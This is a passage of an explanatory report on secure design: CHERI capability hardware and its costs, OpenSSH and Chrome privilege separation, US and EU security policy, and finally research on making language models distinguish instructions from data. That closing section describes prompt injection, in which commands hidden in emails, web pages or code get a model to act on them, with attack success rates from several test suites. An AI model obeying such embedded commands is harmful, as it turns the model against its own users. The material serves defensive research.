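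Software must not be able to forge a capability, so the hardware keeps one extra bit, the tag, for every 128-bit slot of memory. The tag is 1 only if the slot holds a valid capability. Ordinary instructions cannot set it to 1, and if a program writes ordinary data over any part of a capability, the hardware changes the tag to 0. The processor blocks any attempt to access memory using a value whose tag is 0.

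New capabilities can come only from existing ones, and no instruction can widen a capability's bounds or add to its permissions. When the computer starts, it has a single capability for all of memory. The operating system derives a narrower one for each program, and the program's memory allocator derives a still narrower one for each object.

Suppose that a server stores a visitor's 16-byte name at addresses 4000 to 4015 and a secret key directly after it, at 4016 to 4031. The visitor asks the server to repeat the name and claims that it is 32 bytes long. The programmer forgot to check the length. With an ordinary pointer, the server sends back the name followed by the key. (The Heartbleed bug of 2014, which exposed passwords and keys across the web, worked in this way.) On a CHERI processor, the server's pointer to the name is this capability:

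| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Address | 4000 |
| Bounds | 4000 to 4015 |
| Permissions | Read and write |
| Tag | 1 |

The server reads one byte at a time, and the processor checks every read. The first 16 reads pass because the tag is 1, the capability permits reading, and the address is within bounds. The next address, 4016, is out of bounds, so the processor interrupts the program before it reads any of the key. If an attacker overwrites the stored bounds, the tag changes to 0 and the check still fails.

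CHERI also deals with a confused deputy problem in the operating system. When a program asks the operating system to put data in a buffer, it supplies the buffer's address. The operating system can write almost anywhere, so a false address could make it overwrite memory that the program isn't allowed to access. Under CHERI, the program supplies a capability instead, and the operating system uses it to write only within the program's own bounds.

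A machine-checked proof confirms that the instruction set of Morello, Arm's CHERI test processor, preserves its key security properties whatever code the processor runs. The proof covers only the specification, so a mistake in the circuits could still break the guarantee.

Preventing use-after-free bugs takes additional work. A capability stays valid after the program frees the memory it points to, so it can still be used to access whatever the program puts there next. To stop this, the system can revoke old capabilities by finding them and clearing their tags before it reuses the memory. CHERI hardware makes revocation possible, but a particular system may not carry it out. Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, writes that CHERI does not provide this kind of safety and that there are no plans to add it. But CHERI's developers list it among their work since 2019, and Sun, Singer and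 Wang (2025), in *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, describe how the hardware supports it.

Estimates of the share of flaws CHERI would stop vary with what people count. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* cites two studies of past vulnerabilities, which put the share at over 67% for Microsoft's software and 74% for open-source desktop programs. Faily objects that by default CHERI deals with only two of the ten leading types of software weakness. Both claims can be right, because some types are far more common than others, and the default settings leave out use-after-free.

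### What it costs

Morello was the first chip on which anyone could measure CHERI's overhead at realistic speeds. Arm, which designs the processors in nearly all smartphones, made it as part of a UK programme that the University of Cambridge values at £187 million, including more than £50 million from Arm. The schedule allowed twelve months, so Arm adapted an existing processor it had tuned for ordinary pointers.

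In *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (2023), Watson, Clarke and colleagues measured the slowdown on seven programs from SPECint 2006, a standard test suite, using reduced inputs. They ran Morello's design on reprogrammable chips, which let them change the design and retest it.

| Version | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Morello as built, with full protection | 28.0% |
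| With software that works around its poor prediction of jumps | 15.0% |
| With two hardware corrections as well | 5.7% |
| Projection for an optimised design | 1.8–3.0% |

The 15% figure is for a system with only partial protection, because the software workaround gives some up. The projection comes from ordinary code with its pointers padded to double size, which isolates the one overhead CHERI cannot avoid. It assumes that better engineering would remove the others. The additions increased the chip area of the processor cores and their caches by less than 6%.

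Sun and colleagues tested 20 programs on an actual Morello board and found that the average hides a great deal.

| Program | Ordinary pointers | Full CHERI protection | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation (lbm) | 38.0 s | 35.0 s | −8% |
| Text generation by a language model (LLaMA.cpp) | 477.9 s | 484.1 s | +1% |
| Chess-like game search (deepsjeng) | 67.4 s | 78.9 s | +17% |
| Database (SQLite) | 18.2 s | 29.3 s | +61% |
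| JavaScript interpreter (QuickJS) | 22.5 s | 59.9 s | +166% |

Programs that mostly work through long lists of numbers, as a language model does, contain few pointers and lose almost no speed. Databases and interpreters are full of pointers. When each pointer doubles in size, less of the program's data fits in the processor's fast caches, so the processor waits for main memory more often. SQLite was still 55% slower with the workaround for the jump-prediction problem, so that problem explains little of its loss. Further hardware corrections would help, but a projection from seven programs is weak evidence that a database would end up only 2 or 3% slower. Codasip reports that its X730, designed for CHERI from the start, loses less than 5% in speed and needs less than 5% more chip area than the version without CHERI.

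Adapting software requires changing little of its code. Developers changed only 0.02% of KDE, a complete desktop environment, to move it to Morello. By 2023, more than 70 organisations had adapted over 100 million lines of open-source code. For owners of old C programs, needing so few changes is CHERI's main advantage over Rust, which would require them to rewrite everything. Operating system kernels are harder to adapt because they do more with raw addresses. In August 2025, Linux developers first got a kernel running with capabilities for all its pointers.

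### Fifteen teams and a year of porting

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory wanted to know how engineers with no special attachment to CHERI would find the change, so it gave Morello boards and funding to 15 teams from companies and universities. The teams spent up to 12 months porting software of their choice, including drone controls, vehicle monitoring and a smart camera. Faily analysed their final reports and grouped the blockers they had met into six types.

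| Blocker | An example |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | One team couldn't install a Python package because nobody had ported the libraries it needed |
| Scarce knowledge | Instructions were out of date, or assumed the reader was already an expert |
| Missing tools | Debuggers failed to link a crash to the line of code behind it, so one team fell back on printing messages |
| Performance | A popular communication framework lost up to 35% of its throughput |
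| Unstable platform | Boards reset themselves, and Wi-Fi slowed down unpredictably |
| Technical debt | A common build tool judged whether a machine was 32-bit or 64-bit by the size of its pointers, and 128-bit pointers broke it |

The teams also reported that CHERI's tools found memory bugs that others had missed, that code quality generally improved, and that the porting itself was often trivial. One team adapted a library of 216,650 lines by adding 10 lines and changing 39, again about 0.02%. However, finding the lines that need changing can take far longer than changing them.

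Faily also identifies five ways in which CHERI could introduce vulnerabilities if engineers set it up badly. Information can leak between compartments, the sealed-off parts into which CHERI can divide a program. Poor management of compartments can use up all the memory. Old capabilities can outlive the objects they point to. Default compiler settings reduce protection to improve compatibility. Engineers with unreliable tools may resort to insecure workarounds to get a program running. Even when CHERI works as intended, blocking a memory error usually stops the program, which could be dangerous if the program is flying a drone.

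No team set out to make its product secure, and few did any security testing beyond some out-of-bounds reads. The study is therefore much better evidence of how much work it takes to adopt CHERI than of how well it protects. Only one team had extensive experience with CHERI, and the board was experimental. Most of the blockers are to be expected on any platform with few users, and they would shrink if more people used it. The exceptions are the performance problems and the assumptions about pointer size, which follow from CHERI's larger pointers.

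### Nobody wants to go first

Capability hardware has been slow to gain users for reasons that have little to do with its design. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the UK's technology ministry, describes a deadlock in which chip makers won't produce hardware that has no software, software companies won't write for hardware that doesn't exist, and customers don't ask for either because they are largely unaware of the risk. According to the study, phone makers are unlikely to adopt CHERI soon. Phone chips have little spare room, and a security feature would take space from features that buyers notice. The study describes small embedded devices, such as industrial controllers, as more promising because their chips are cheaper to redesign and many don't have much old software.

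CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) finds that adoption is growing but remains concentrated in evaluations, prototypes and early pilots. Software has advanced faster than hardware, and most organisations still use reprogrammable chips, prototypes or development boards because few production chips are available. Other obstacles it lists are fragmented tools, a shortage of skilled people, gaps in certification, unfinished standards and limited commercial demand. The standard for CHERI on RISC-V, an open processor design that much of the current work uses, was still at draft 0.9.3 in January 2026, according to CHERI Alliance's *Towards a reference QEMU for CHERI platform emulation* (2026).

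The Alliance exists to promote CHERI, and Finney (2026) says in *CHERI Adoption Programme* that the UK government paid for the assessment. Both would presumably have liked to report strong demand, so the admission that demand is limited is more credible. Finney's interim list of advances includes a prototype chip called ICENI and designs in progress at other manufacturers, so the supply of chips may improve before demand does.

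### Cheaper protection that shipped

Other hardware defences have reached far more people by offering less protection. Intel's Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) appeared in its processors in 2015. Like CHERI, MPX checked pointers against bounds, but it kept pointers their usual size by storing the bounds in separate tables, which took time to look up. If older code changed a pointer without updating the table, MPX let that pointer access any address, whereas a CHERI capability that loses its tag can't be used to access memory. MPX also didn't prevent use-after-free errors. *Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko et al., 2018) measured an average slowdown of about 50%. Millions of computers had MPX, but very little software ever used it. The GCC compiler dropped it in 2019 and Linux in 2020, and Intel left it out of later processors.

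Arm's Memory Tagging Extension divides memory into 16-byte blocks and gives each block a four-bit number, called a tag (unrelated to CHERI's tag bit). When a program creates an object, the allocator picks a tag for the object's blocks and puts the same tag in the unused top bits of the pointer. When the program uses the pointer, the processor checks that the two tags match. In the server example, the name might have tag 3 and the key tag 9, so reading on from the name into the key would fail. The allocator can change the blocks' tags when the program frees an object, so memory tagging also catches many use-after-free bugs. Pointers keep their size, and most programs need no changes.

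Four bits allow only 16 numbers, and nothing prevents a program from forging one. A random guess succeeds one time in 16, so an attacker who makes 11 independent guesses has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. As with address randomisation, a wrong guess normally crashes the program, but unlike CHERI's protection, this one still depends on luck and on keeping the numbers secret.

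Google offered memory tagging on its Pixel 8 phone in 2023, but users had to switch it on. Apple turned on its version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, by default when it introduced the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It checks tags at every memory access in the core of the operating system and in more than 70 other system processes. Apple combined this with allocators that keep different types of data apart and with measures to stop attackers from discovering the tags. Apple didn't have to wait for another company to go first because it designs the processor, the operating system and the compiler itself. An AI developer that trains its own model and writes the software around it has a similar freedom.

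For phones, Apple's partial guarantee is clearly better today than CHERI, because it has shipped and makes most memory bugs much harder to exploit, while CHERI can't protect a phone that doesn't contain it. Shipping is not enough, though. MPX also shipped, but programmers ignored it because it was optional, slow and easy to bypass by accident.

The best argument for holding out for CHERI is that partial defences can use up the money and chip space that a fuller one needs, while attackers learn to get around them, as they did with stack canaries and address randomisation. A one-in-16 chance of an attack getting through is more worrying now that AI models can find bugs cheaply and retry an attack many times. The argument is strongest for equipment such as power-grid controllers and military vehicles, which may run the same C code for decades with few updates. Its owners cannot count on replacing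 a weak defence later, and 0.02% of the code is a small amount to change for CHERI. But they buy far fewer chips than phone makers do, so on their own they give manufacturers little reason to produce CHERI chips.

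## What made secure design spread, and what held it back?

CHERI can spread only if chip makers, software companies and buyers adopt it at about the same time. The developers of the remote-login program OpenSSH and of Google's Chrome browser had an easier task, because each team could split its own program into parts with different privileges and ship the result as an update. Governments have since tried to get other software makers to do comparable work, by persuasion in the United States and by law in the European Union.

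### A small change to OpenSSH

The part of OpenSSH that handled connections from users who hadn't yet logged in originally ran as superuser, the account that can do anything on the machine. It needed that power for only a few tasks, such as checking a password, but an attacker who found a suitable bug got all of it. Provos and colleagues split the program so that only one part, the monitor, kept that power. The part that handles these connections runs under an otherwise unused identity and can access only an empty directory in the file system.

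The monitor will help set up the encrypted connection, look up a user name and check a password only in that order, so an attacker who takes over the exposed process can't skip ahead.

The hard part came after a successful login, when the process should gain the user's rights. Unix doesn't let an unprivileged process change its identity, so the exposed process saves its state and exits, and the monitor starts a new process under the user's identity to continue the work. That state included a half-finished stream of compressed data that could not be restarted, so Provos and his co-authors wrote a special memory allocator to transfer it. The program at the other end of the connection needed no changes.

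The redesign changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Afterwards, 32% of the code, counting libraries, still ran with special privilege. If bugs are spread evenly, about two thirds would no longer give an attacker extra rights. The share may be higher, because the code that handles a stranger's data is the easiest to attack, and much of it now runs without privilege. A login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

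Provos and colleagues checked the design against five bugs that had let attackers become superuser, three of them without logging in. One was in zlib, a compression library by other developers, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Two were discovered only after the split was in place. The first was in code that passes on login tickets. With the split, an attacker who used it would get only the rights of the account they had logged in to. The second was in a login method and had given attackers who had not logged in control of the machine. With the split, it would leave them in the empty directory.

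OpenSSH turned privilege separation on by default and, according to its later notes, eventually made it mandatory. The mail program Postfix and the file server vsftpd had already used similar designs. But most programmers did not adopt this approach. *Privman* (Kilpatrick, 2003) offered a library to make the separation easier, because existing ways of writing secure Unix software were not gaining acceptance.

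### Chrome and the price of Site Isolation

Around 2008, browsers began to run each web page's code in a sandbox, a process that cannot touch the user's files and must go through a more privileged browser process for anything it needs. Attackers could then no longer install malware through a bug in the page-drawing code. But one sandbox often held pages from several websites. A malicious page could open the user's webmail in a frame, and an attacker who took over the process could read the messages in its memory.

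Site Isolation gives every website its own process, and the browser process blocks each one from getting data that belongs to another site. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes five years of work by about 350 contributors, who added or changed some 450,000 lines. Nearly every feature that dealt with a whole page had to change. Searching for a word on a page, for example, now requires collecting results from several processes without sharing any process's results with the others.

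Much of the effort went into not breaking existing websites. A page should not be able to read HTML from another site, but many servers label their JavaScript files as HTML. Blocking files by label alone would have stopped 20% of responses. Chrome's filter also checks the start of each file and blocks under 1%, but it lets a file through when it can't confirm the type.

The project began as a defence against ordinary bugs. In January 2018, researchers published the Spectre attack. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces of the data stay in its cache, and an attacker can work out the data by timing later reads. JavaScript on a web page could use this to read other data in the same process, even if the browser had no bugs.

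| Response | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make the browser's clocks less precise | Disrupted web applications such as AutoCAD | Attackers can build other clocks |
| Compile JavaScript more defensively | Up to 15% slower on some tasks | Misses some variants of the attack |
| Site Isolation | 9–13% more memory | Does not stop attacks that reach into other processes |

Google launched Site Isolation on desktop computers in July 2018. Among real users, median memory use rose from 610 to 685 megabytes. Pages began to appear at most 2.25% later overall, although at the 25th percentile, going back or forward a page took 227 milliseconds instead of 177. Reis and colleagues write that the Chrome team accepted the extra memory use because attacks like Spectre were severe and the alternatives had drawbacks.

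Google had already released partial versions of Site Isolation, so it might have launched the full one eventually without Spectre. Spectre threatened phones too, but they have less memory to spare, which seems to have limited the rollout there. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) reports that Chrome for Android started by isolating only sites where users enter passwords. Mozilla followed with its own version for Firefox, which needed work from nearly every Firefox engineering team, according to gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission*.

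Reports of bugs that let one site read another's pages fell from nine in the six months before Site Isolation launched to two in the six months after, and it blocked both of those. These numbers are small, and bug hunters may have moved on to more rewarding kinds of bugs. Better evidence is that Site Isolation stops attackers from using 94 such bugs reported between 2014 and 2018, as long as the data is of a type it protects.

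### The American pledge

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly, CISA's director at the time, compares software to cars before seat belts, when people blamed drivers for deaths that better design would have prevented. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge.

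Signers of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise a year of good-faith effort towards seven goals: wider use of multi-factor login, fewer default passwords, fewer vulnerabilities of at least one common type, easier patching, a policy that lets outsiders test their products, complete public records of flaws, and logs that help customers detect a break-in. Only the goal about types of vulnerability bears directly on built-in guarantees. Suggested ways to meet it include using parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection and making a plan to move to memory-safe languages. CISA neither enforces the pledge nor checks whether companies keep it.

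CISA and the FBI have also called memory-unsafe code a bad practice. In October 2024, they asked makers of existing products written in languages such as C to publish a plan for memory safety by 1 January 2026, but this guidance was also voluntary.

Companies kept signing the pledge, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) gives a total of 367 by June 2026. There is much less evidence of results. In June 2025, when about 300 companies had signed, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten. Some of those ten had made real changes. Snowflake, a data-storage company, announced that it would block password-only logins. But most of the linked posts that name a particular change are about logins, and only one title mentions reducing a type of vulnerability. This is consistent with companies choosing the easier goals. Other signers may have made progress without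 reporting it, and some that did report might have made the same changes without the pledge.

Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the Secure by Design campaign, resigned from CISA in April 2025. Companies were urging the agency to ease its pressure on them at the time, according to TechCentral.ie's *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025). That July, Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025) reported that a third of CISA's staff had left. CISA was also not among the first government agencies to get access to Anthropic's bug-finding model Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

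CISA still promotes the idea. In August 2026 it published a review of recent vulnerabilities, summarised in Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026). CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, and 41.5% of them belong to types that have been among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security adds that the review does not address why years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered. The 41.5% is weak evidence against the pledge, because the catalogue includes flaws from before 2024 and products of companies that never signed. The same month, more than 200 companies signed a letter on cyber defence in the age of AI. *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026) points out that this letter also has no binding targets.

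Easterly argues that software will get safer only when the public demands it, as happened with cars. But US law also required carmakers to put seat belts in new cars starting in 1968.

### The European law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) creates such a duty for nearly all software and connected hardware sold in the EU. It takes effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
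| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including the security requirements for products |

A manufacturer that learns of such a vulnerability or incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. Until September, companies had mostly shared this information voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*).

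The requirements for products go further. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the main ones. A product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. Manufacturers must also limit the ways an attacker can get into a product and reduce the damage an incident can do. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

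The Act does not require anyone to use a memory-safe language or separate privileges. It requires security appropriate to the risks, and a manufacturer could argue that a C program with stack canaries and address randomisation provides it. The ban on *known* vulnerabilities may be the stronger incentive. AI tools now find bugs cheaply, so a company that scans its C code before release will find more bugs that it must fix. The Act also requires regular testing, which makes it harder for a company to avoid finding bugs by not looking.

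Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the Act's security requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The reporting duty still applies to them, even after support ends (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Android's record suggests that rules for new products can achieve a lot where developers maintain the old code. The exemption is more worrying for industrial equipment that stays in use for decades and is rarely updated. The main duties are still a year away, so nobody knows yet how much the Act will improve security.

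### Why the market pays too little for security

Buyers can easily compare the price and features of two programs, but not how many undiscovered flaws each one has. If the safer program costs more, most buyers will choose the other, so the maker of the safer one has little reason to keep paying for safety. The Act's preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), names this lack of information as one of the two problems the law should address. Public counts of a product's flaws don't solve it, because CISA warns that a company working to remove a type of vulnerability may report more flaws for a while, which can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Buyers also learn little from the list of pledge signers, since nobody checks what the signers do.

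Much of the harm also falls on people other than the maker. Suppose a redesign would cost a software company $2 million and prevent breaches that would cost the company $500,000 in lost sales and its customers $10 million. The redesign is worth $8.5 million overall, but the company would lose $1.5 million by doing it. A law that made the company bear a little over 15% of its customers' losses would make the redesign worthwhile for the company. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) argues that makers profit from speed while the burden of staying safe falls on those least able to carry it. Zabierek and Lord founded the nonprofit in November 2026 to change these incentives.

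The first company to adopt a new design usually spends the most on it, because the tools are immature and few engineers know how to use them. Some of what it learns also helps its competitors. Google had to find out which websites would break under Site Isolation, and it published what it found. It can therefore make sense for each company to wait, even when all of them would gain from the change.

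### Designs that repaid some of their cost

Secure design can also save work or improve performance. Google's Android engineers spent less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones and rolled them back less often. Provos and colleagues found that splitting OpenSSH forced them to clean up the interfaces between its parts, which made the code easier to understand and audit. After Chrome isolated sites from one another, Google could restore precise timers and remove the compiler defenses that had slowed JavaScript.

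The Chrome example is weaker than it looks because Google only recovered speed it had given up a few months earlier as an emergency response to Spectre. The other savings went to developers who maintain the same code for many years, so a company that sells a device and moves on to the next model would save less. The savings were also hard to predict. Google couldn't have known how rarely it would roll back Rust changes until its engineers had written a lot of Rust, so a manager deciding whether to start can see the costs but not the savings.

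In the table below, a plus means that a factor helped, a minus that it hindered, and a zero that it played no part. Legal duty did not drive any of the transitions. OpenSSH spread even though its developers did the work and server owners got most of the benefit, probably because so little work was needed. CHERI differs most clearly from the rest in how much it depends on others. Four cases are too few to rank the factors, and three of them come from well-known projects that succeeded.

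| Factor | OpenSSH privilege separation | Chrome Site Isolation | Rust in Android | CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility with existing work | + 2% of lines changed | + Few websites broke, after five years of work | + New Rust code runs beside old C++ | + Very few lines change, but finding them takes time |
| Performance cost | + Too small to notice | − 9–13% more memory | + No garbage collector | − 28% slower on the first test chip, though a better design should cut this |
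| Visible measure of benefit | + Contained five serious bugs | + Blocked a demonstrated attack | + Memory bugs fell by over four fifths | − Few products to measure |
| Who pays and who gains | − Developers paid, server owners gained | + Google paid, and also runs websites that gained | + Google paid and gained | − Chip makers pay, device owners gain |
| Dependence on others moving first | + None | + Little | + Little | − Chip makers, software companies and buyers wait for each other |
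| Legal duty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Outcome** | Default, then mandatory | Default on desktop, partial on phones | About 5 million lines by 2025 | Mostly trials and prototypes in 2026 |

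## Can a model be built to tell instructions from data?

OpenSSH and Chrome could separate privileges because operating systems already keep processes apart. A standard language model has no comparable boundary between its owner's instructions and a stranger's email. Researchers have tried to build one by labelling every token with its source and, more recently, by limiting the model's attention to untrusted text. These changes make prompt injection harder, in some tests much harder, but so far none of them both rules it out and lets the model use everything it reads.

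### One word, one embedding

A standard language model has only one embedding for each token, so it receives the word "delete" as the same list of numbers whether the owner typed it or a stranger hid it in a web page. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that the only other information the model receives about a token is its position. Computers had the same problem with bytes until non-executable memory let processors block data from running as code.

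Developers compensate with markers, special tokens that show where the user's message or a web page begins and ends. Wu and colleagues see two weaknesses in this. The signal may fade over a long document because only a few tokens carry it, and an attacker may be able to imitate the markers. The model also has to learn from examples that a marker applies to the thousands of tokens after it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models learn this distinction. They put identical passages of web text inside the markers for different roles, such as user and tool, and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal numbers. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When they then put real user messages inside the markers for tool output, the classifier still gave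 them, on average, a 76–88% probability of being user text in each of four models. The models evidently recognised user text more by its style than by its markers, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

They also ran 1,000 test injections against an agent. Injections that the classifier rated least like user text succeeded 2% of the time, and those it rated most like user text succeeded 70%. Role confusion is the most likely explanation, because the injected command was the same every time and only the text around it varied. Still, this is a correlation, and text that resembles a user's might also be persuasive for other reasons. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the classifier to a Qwen and a Gemma model to see whether it could help detect injections. In this test, which the paper calls exploratory, the classifier scored between 0.63 and 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is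 chance and 1 is perfect.

### Giving each role its own embedding

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), developed by Wu and colleagues, labels every token instead of only the boundaries. The four labels are system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output. The model learns a list of numbers for each label and adds it to the embedding of every token with that label, so "delete" in an email has a different embedding from "delete" in a user's request. A model with embeddings of 512 numbers would need only 4 × 512 = 2,048 more weights. Wu and colleagues report that ISE raised average resistance to injections in outside data by up to 15.75%.

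ASIDE uses a fixed rotation where ISE uses a learned offset. It divides the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

For example, the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Its length stays the same, √10, and the new pair is at a right angle to the old one, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Since this is true of every pair, the whole data embedding is at a right angle to the instruction embedding of the same word. The rotation also preserves distances between words, so "delete" is as close to "erase" among data tokens as among instruction tokens. The model can therefore reuse much of what it learned in pretraining. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on one model, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

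They measured separation with SEP, short for "Should it be executed or processed?", a test some of them had helped design. SEP has 9,160 cases, each with an instruction and some data. The tester adds a probe, an unrelated instruction that leaves a recognisable trace in the answer if the model carries it out. For example, if the task is to summarise a recipe, the probe might ask for the capital of Peru. The probe goes among the instructions in one run and inside the data in another. A model scores well if it carries out the probe in the first run but not in the second.

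### What ASIDE achieved

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned a standard, an ISE and an ASIDE version of each of six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The standard version had markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. They trained all the versions on the same ordinary instructions, with no attack examples, so differences between them should come from the architecture.

Compared with the standard versions, ASIDE raised the SEP score by between 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 (Mistral 7B). The Mistral result is less impressive than it looks, because with ASIDE that model carried out only 25.3% of the probes it was supposed to carry out, down from 45.0%. In the other five models, this share changed by less than eight points in either direction. A second test showed no loss of usefulness, and Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to the brittleness of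 the first measure.

ASIDE also reduced the average success rate of most attacks.

| Test | Standard version | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA-text: commands hidden in emails, web pages and other text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA-code: commands hidden in code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution: the same commands, placed differently | 45% | 36% |
| RuLES: a user tries to make the model break a rule | 72.1% | 72.1% |

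The BIPIA-text result is the most convincing, because all six models improved. On StruQ out-of-distribution, nearly all of the average gain came from Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The average for the other four barely changed, from 50.2% to 49.4%, and one of them, Llama 2 7B, got worse. On RuLES, the average did not change, but Llama 3.1 8B rose from 66.0% to 78.4%. On average, ISE made almost no difference to the BIPIA and StruQ results, which is hard to reconcile with the gains originally reported for it.

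In an experiment on 1,000 SEP cases, Zverev and colleagues left the probe inside the data but gave its tokens the embeddings of instruction tokens. The ASIDE model then carried out the probe almost twice as often. Nothing else had changed, so the rotation of the data embeddings must have been responsible for part of the model's resistance.

In all these tests, the model received one instruction with some data and answered once, whereas agents work through many steps. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that can use tools. The adapted model lost most of its ability to use tools, completing 10% of tasks on one agent benchmark and almost none on three others. Shilov and colleagues were promoting a competing method, though they say they tried several ways of adapting ASIDE. They think similar losses on other tasks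 came from fine-tuning the whole model on narrow, single-exchange data, so the rotation itself may not be the cause.

These results don't change ASIDE's grade as a structural aid. An attacker can't prevent the rotation through anything written in an email, but the same architecture fine-tuned with the labels reversed would presumably learn to follow instructions in emails and ignore those from its owner.

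### The inseparability theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that a standard model can never guarantee complete protection. Their theorem concerns a property they call semantic-faithful control, which a model has if its decisions about whether to refuse a request, use a tool or save something to memory depend only on what an untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. The same request must lead to the same decision whether it is written in plain text or in an unusual encoding.

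The theorem applies to models that meet three conditions. Instructions and data go through the same layers, no tamper-proof mechanism keeps them apart, and the model's decisions come from those same layers. It exempts three kinds of design:

- separate encoders, which process instructions and data in different networks that exchange only limited information
- hard attention masks, which block untrusted text from the calculations behind the decisions
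- policy engines, which are ordinary software outside the model that decides what it may do

The proof begins with the difficulty of telling where a token came from. Let TV be the total variation distance between the internal representations of trusted and untrusted tokens. It is 0 if the two groups look identical and 1 if they never overlap. With equal numbers of each, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes at a rate of

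½ × (1 − TV).

If TV is 0.9, for example, it misclassifies 5% of tokens. The second step is that untrusted text must affect the model's decisions, because a model that ignored it couldn't use it. Finally, the same meaning can be worded in endlessly many ways. Training covers only some of them, so good behaviour on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues prove that the representations of instructions and data overlap at the input, where the same word has the same embedding in both. They only assume that the overlap continues in the deeper layers, which produce the decisions. By then the model has combined each word with its context, so "delete" in an email may have a quite different representation from "delete" in an instruction.

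They do offer measurements from five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The maximum mean discrepancy between system prompts and user messages rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 and then fell to 0.76. But this measure can be well below its maximum even when two groups never overlap. The two groups also differed in subject and style, so the measurements don't isolate the effect of who wrote the text. In ASIDE models, a simple classifier distinguished instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy in the early layers, though on a limited set of prompts. This suggests that the overlap isn't inevitable.

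The last step of the argument doesn't depend on the overlap. Even if a model could always identify each token's source, its learned weights would still determine how it used that information, and a finite number of examples can't show that it will use it correctly every time. The conclusion therefore survives without the assumption, but this also makes it less surprising, because no trained property comes with such a guarantee.

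For the same reason, the argument still partly applies to ASIDE. Pant and colleagues present ASIDE as an early instance of the separation they call for, and it does remove the overlap at the input. But data tokens still influence the model's decisions through attention, and the model still has to learn how to treat them. The theorem doesn't cover labels that stay unchanged through every layer, but ASIDE applies its label only once, and later layers can alter it.

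The proof's last step, from "cannot guarantee" to "fails", also doesn't follow, because training that doesn't guarantee a property can still produce it. For example, a model whose weights made it refuse everything would be useless, but it would have semantic-faithful control. An agent that obeyed every command in every email, however the command was encoded, would also have it, so the property isn't the same as resistance to prompt injection. The theorem gives developers a good reason to want enforcement from masks or outside software, but it doesn't prove that every standard model has a flaw an attacker can exploit.

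### Turning down attention to untrusted text

Shilov and colleagues intervene in attention, the operation through which data influences the rest of the model. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which run in parallel with different weights. Some heads matter more for following instructions and others for copying or finding information, so it might be possible to limit what the heads that matter more for instructions take from an email without stopping the model from reading it.

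Software first labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. Each attention head has a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1, for each combination of labels. The model multiplies each attention weight by its gate, then scales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a head would otherwise give a weight of 0.5 each to the user's request and a sentence in an email. If the gates are 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request gets 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91, and the email gets about 0.09.

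Training changes only the gates, which are 46,080 numbers in Llama 3.3 70B, and leaves the model's original 70 billion weights unchanged. Unlike ASIDE's training data, the examples included injections, and the training rewarded answers that followed the user instead of the injections.

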